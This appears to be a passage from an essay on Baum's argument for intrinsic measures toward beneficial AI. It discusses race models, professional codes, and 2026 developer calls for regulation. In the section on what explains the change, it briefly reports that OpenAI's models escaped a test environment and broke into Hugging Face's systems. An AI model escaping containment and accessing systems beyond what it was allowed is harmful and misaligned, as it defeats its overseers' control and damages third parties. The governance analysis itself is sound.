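A developer can also get rid of the discomfort without changing the design, for instance by deciding the system is safe enough. *Abstracted Away* (2026) argues that AI researchers who cause harm can reduce their discomfort by abstracting further, such as by treating the people affected as variables without context. It also argues that the field's working norms favour researchers who can tolerate a fast pace and suppress moral discomfort. If that is right, reminders may be easiest to ignore for the developers who most need them.

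### Stigma and the boundary between the two kinds of measure

Stigma makes it shameful to build AI that is not beneficial. Colleagues or professional societies might treat a reckless design as something no serious engineer would build. Developers would at first avoid the design to protect their reputations, and might later come to dislike it themselves. Baum cites the effort to recast nuclear weapons as a humanitarian problem, which could serve as a model. But a dangerous AI system is harder to recognise than a nuclear weapon, because it may look just like a safe one until it fails. Stigma also conflicts with the advice to treat developers as good people, unless critics direct it at designs rather than designers.

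It is also hard to classify, since Baum lists it as an intrinsic measure but counts social sanctions as extrinsic. Funding from allies is similarly hard to classify, because a carmaker that pays for safe software gives developers an incentive to choose one design over another. The sad face on a Californian door was also a social penalty, though a very small one.

One solution is to classify measures by the tool they use. Anything that works through a reward or penalty would be extrinsic, including stigma and allies' funding. Norm-building, messengers, framing and commitments would remain intrinsic unless people started shunning colleagues who broke the norm or commitment. Policymakers could then tell which kind of measure they were choosing before trying it.

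Baum's definition of intrinsic measures, however, seems to depend on their effect, since he says that they encourage developers to *want* beneficial AI. On that reading, a fine has an intrinsic effect if it convinces developers that they have a duty to the public, and a conference that changes nobody's mind has none. This effect is hard to observe, but one test is to remove the pressure and see what lasts. J-PAL, a research centre that evaluates social programmes, reports that households whose Opower letters stopped after two years went on saving about 2% of their electricity, while those who still received letters saved 50 to 60% more. The saving that lasted may have come from new habits or more efficient appliances rather than a stronger wish to conserve.

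Baum's claim that intrinsic measures are at least as important as extrinsic ones is much easier to defend if measures are classified by their effect on motivation, because every regulation that wins developers over then counts in favour of intrinsic measures. But the claim also becomes less useful to someone deciding whether to spend money on inspectors or conferences. Classifying measures by tool and recording their effects on motivation separately avoids this problem. A carmaker's grant would count as an incentive, and researchers could ask the engineers it paid, a year after the money ran out, whether they still tested their software as carefully.

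## Reception, objections and the record since 2016

Baum's paper has drawn few detailed responses and hardly any published criticism. Most of the evidence for and against his thesis comes from people who worked on the same problem independently and from AI developers, who made many public statements about safety in 2026.

### Readers who went further than Baum

In December 2016 a donor published a comparison of charities working on AI risk, including Baum's institute. The donor called Baum's paper a "nuanced discussion" of how to raise the issue without alienating people whose help matters, and said it had significantly informed their own thinking.

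In the same comparison, the donor argued more strongly than Baum does against campaigning for regulation. The donor reasoned that officials consult experts when they make policy on technical subjects, so no useful AI law would pass until leading researchers supported it. Campaigning before then might remind researchers of ill-informed opposition to genetically modified food, and researchers who came to see safety law as a burden might also resist voluntary precautions. The donor concluded that taking the case to the general public probably did more harm than good. Baum also worries about backlash, but he assumes that policymakers will keep making rules and asks them to design those rules "in consideration of intrinsic aspects".

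Nuclear power was the only field the donor could think of where scientists were fairly content with strict safety rules. Many of the people who first raised concerns there were scientists.

According to the 2018 review of AGI safety research that lists Baum's intrinsic measures, he argues that they are "more likely to be effective" than regulations. This is a stronger claim than the one in his abstract, where he calls intrinsic measures "at least as important" as extrinsic ones. That wording allows for equal importance and does not settle which works better.

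Other authors cite the paper only in passing. Umbrello (2019), in *Beneficial Artificial Intelligence Coordination by Means of a Value Sensitive Design Approach*, cites it for the term "beneficial AI" but addresses a different question, which values AI designs should serve. He read 223 written submissions and 57 oral testimonies to a British parliamentary committee and found 12 widely shared values, with transparency the most common. A list like this can guide developers who already want to serve such values, but it gives others no reason to use it.

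### When willing developers face competition

The most serious objection to relying on intrinsic measures is that developers who want to build beneficial AI may still be unable to. A manager may reject a safer design, or a competitor may skip safety precautions and reach the market first.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 model of a race between AI teams, published in the same journal as Baum's paper, shows how competition can undermine safety even when nobody wants a disaster. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. If there is a disaster, every team gets a payoff of 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each of the others gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility between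 the teams. Teams don't mind who wins when *e* = 0 and get nothing from a rival's success when *e* = 1.

Suppose the teams know one another's capability and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which is also roughly its expected payoff from doing so. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is worthwhile if

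*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

The leader can therefore raise its safety only as far as *d*/*e*, its lead divided by the level of hostility, before the runner-up has a reason to skip precautions and overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and complete hostility (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the hostility raises safety to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40%. If hostility is 0.3 or lower, the leader can take every precaution.

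This partly supports Baum, because a change in attitudes reduces the danger without a regulator. A stronger wish to avoid disaster also helps. If the teams in the model counted a disaster as a loss of 1 instead of a payoff of 0, the leader's safety level would double, up to the maximum of 1.

In a close race, however, this is far too little. With a lead of 0.05 and complete hostility, safety is only 0.05, and doubling it still leaves a 90% chance of disaster. If a regulator, which the 2016 model doesn't have, could hold both teams to a minimum safety level of 0.9, the runner-up could no longer overtake by dropping below that level. The leader could then raise its own safety to about 0.95 and still finish first. When competitors are nearly level, an enforceable rule can therefore make the race much safer than goodwill can.

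Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), also treat safety as a collective action problem, in which competition leads companies to invest too little in it. They look for conditions that make cooperation easier, such as trust between companies and little harm to a company that cooperates when others don't. Their proposals include opening more of the work to outside oversight and correcting mistaken beliefs about AI development, which resembles Baum's advice on the language of AI races. Korinek and Balwit, in *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), argue that developers' norms constrain companies but are insufficient alone. Companies that depend on scarce engineers have to give some weight to what those engineers refuse to do, though others may take the place of engineers who refuse.

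Baum could point out that he favours combining the two kinds of measure and never argued that motivation could replace rules. The objection still implies a limit to what dedicated intrinsic measures can do without rules. His 2018 proposal to reconcile the field's factions doesn't remove that limit, because it too relies mainly on what researchers care about.

*Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021), by Cihon, Schuett and Baum, goes further than his earlier work on companies. It surveys how managers, workers and investors can change a company's AI activities, and how outsiders such as competitors, journalists and governments can do so. One case is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google's developers had no authority to cancel the company's contract, but together they could influence the managers who did. Thousands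 of employees protested in 2018, and Google decided not to renew it.

A dispute in 2026 tested that kind of influence against stronger pressure. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged their employers to resist similar demands, while both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Baum counts the military among the allies that want safe AI, but here it pressed for looser restrictions than the staff wanted, so developers' values were a defence against an outside demand.

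### A code of ethics that changed nothing

Professional codes are among the most common attempts to give developers shared norms. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, which asks members to avoid harm and serve the public good. The researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios involving ethical decisions at work. They told some participants to consider the code and observed no effect on their answers compared with those of a control group.

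This is more direct evidence than the studies of showers and electricity meters, because the participants were software developers or were training to become developers. It counts against the idea that an organisation can change decisions just by pointing people to a document. But a single instruction is a weak substitute for the norms Baum has in mind, which people learn from colleagues whose respect they want. A study of 168 people could also have missed a modest effect. Like the experiment that Nguyen and colleagues planned with AI developers, it relied on answers to scenarios rather than conduct at work.

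### Developers asking for outside rules

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that they didn't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told her that "they don't want a pause" but want the option later, with support from a third party.

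On the first day, akrolsmir (2026) posted a copy of the list as *Pacing the Frontier*. It has 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. They included chief scientists and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but also recruiters and sales staff, so the total overstates the number of AI developers. Nearly a quarter signed anonymously.

Many of the comments that developers attached to their signatures resemble the competition objection. Jon Wolverton, a software engineer at Google, wrote that competition seemed to make all the labs "minimize their work on catastrophic risks", even though most industry leaders thought things could go terribly wrong. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes the same point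 about countries, which also risk defeat if they slow down alone.

Baum reasoned that outside measures generally assume that developers don't want beneficial designs. Here, people who said they wanted safety asked for outside help for that reason. Staff who asked for a rule are more likely to help inspectors enforce it, so their wish for safety still affects whether the rule would succeed. But their request also suggests that a lack of concern is no longer the main obstacle at the most advanced companies.

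The signatories disagreed about how much government involvement they wanted. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic asked for "binding regulatory oversight" because she thought voluntary commitments were not enough. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI signed with mixed feelings, as someone "firmly opposed to regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government became involved. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, said that antitrust rules hamper coordination. If she is right, existing outside rules hinder companies that want to work together on safety.

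The statement may itself also be an intrinsic measure. Schulman said he signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Jeff Klingner of Google expected coordination to become possible once people at rival labs, and in China and the United States, could see that the others also wanted to slow down. Cooter similarly explained that an announcement can change behaviour by changing what people expect of one another. Unlike dog owners in Berkeley, the signatories mostly can't comply on their own.

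### Staying, leaving and lobbying

One of the signatories, Jacob Coxon, announced his resignation from Anthropic six weeks later. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on them, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He suggested that other researchers use the moment to "call for different conditions", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

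Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had also signed, publicly agreed with much of this. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". But he stayed, and said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Two developers with similar fears made opposite choices, which suggests that persuading developers to care about safety doesn't determine what they will do.

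Anthropic's record gives some reason to doubt that good intentions are enough. The company has made responsible development central to its identity, but The Next Web reports that in February 2026 the company abandoned a unilateral commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules for more capable models.

Amodei, whom Baum interviewed a decade earlier, now wants legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the size of the risks depends largely on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, a division close to Baum's. His proposals include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also lists steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reports Amodei's warning that the public should not trust big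 technology companies to regulate themselves.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". He had already objected to a bill that he attributed to Anthropic. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier system, and Sacks warned that it would eventually cover much smaller start-ups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous and that regulation can change them, but he is suspicious because Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

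In the race model, a minimum safety standard lets the leading team take more precautions and still win. A leader who cares about safety and a leader who cares only about winning could both support it, which makes motive hard to establish here. The details of a proposal are better evidence of motive. A low threshold that burdened small competitors would fit the charge of capture, while powers to halt the largest company's training would be harder to explain that way.

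Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability to government approval and thinks worried companies should slow down. In Baum's terms, he would combine an incentive with developers' own restraint and do without constraints. But the signatories say that no lab can risk slowing down alone, and liability is weakest against the catastrophes they fear most.

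The donor's prediction from 2016 looks half right. As with nuclear power, many of the field's own scientists have raised the alarm about AI, so a campaign for rules no longer has to come from outsiders. But their support has not produced a law. Stanton describes American legislation as largely stalled, although Democrats may revive it when they take control of Congress in January 2027.

### What could explain the change

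The demand for rules from developers in 2026 does not prove that norms had changed first, because a frightening accident may be a simpler explanation. On 21 July, a week before the statement appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan writes that the incident alarmed people inside and outside the labs. It may have persuaded more developers than a decade of conferences and respected messengers did, but nobody seems to have measured the same people's attitudes before and after it.

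The statement was also less independent of management than an employee letter usually is. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape its language. Staff who sign a text that their employer helped write, and that their own chief scientist also signed, take less risk than the Google employees who opposed Project Maven. Some may have signed out of conviction and others because it was expected of them. Such an expectation would be a social norm, though perhaps one about loyalty to the company.

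Signatures are also weak evidence of how researchers design their systems. Many leading AI researchers had signed an open letter about safe and beneficial AI in 2015, a year before Baum described a field with little regard for social impacts. The list of 2026 signatories doesn't show whether they test their systems more thoroughly than colleagues who didn't sign.

Recruitment is a further complication. Anthropic supplied almost half the names, and a company known for safety will attract people who already care about it, so its staff could be unusually concerned without anyone there having changed their mind. Departures could have the opposite effect. In October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs. If many do, a later survey of the labs would find less concern about safety, even if no developer's views had changed.
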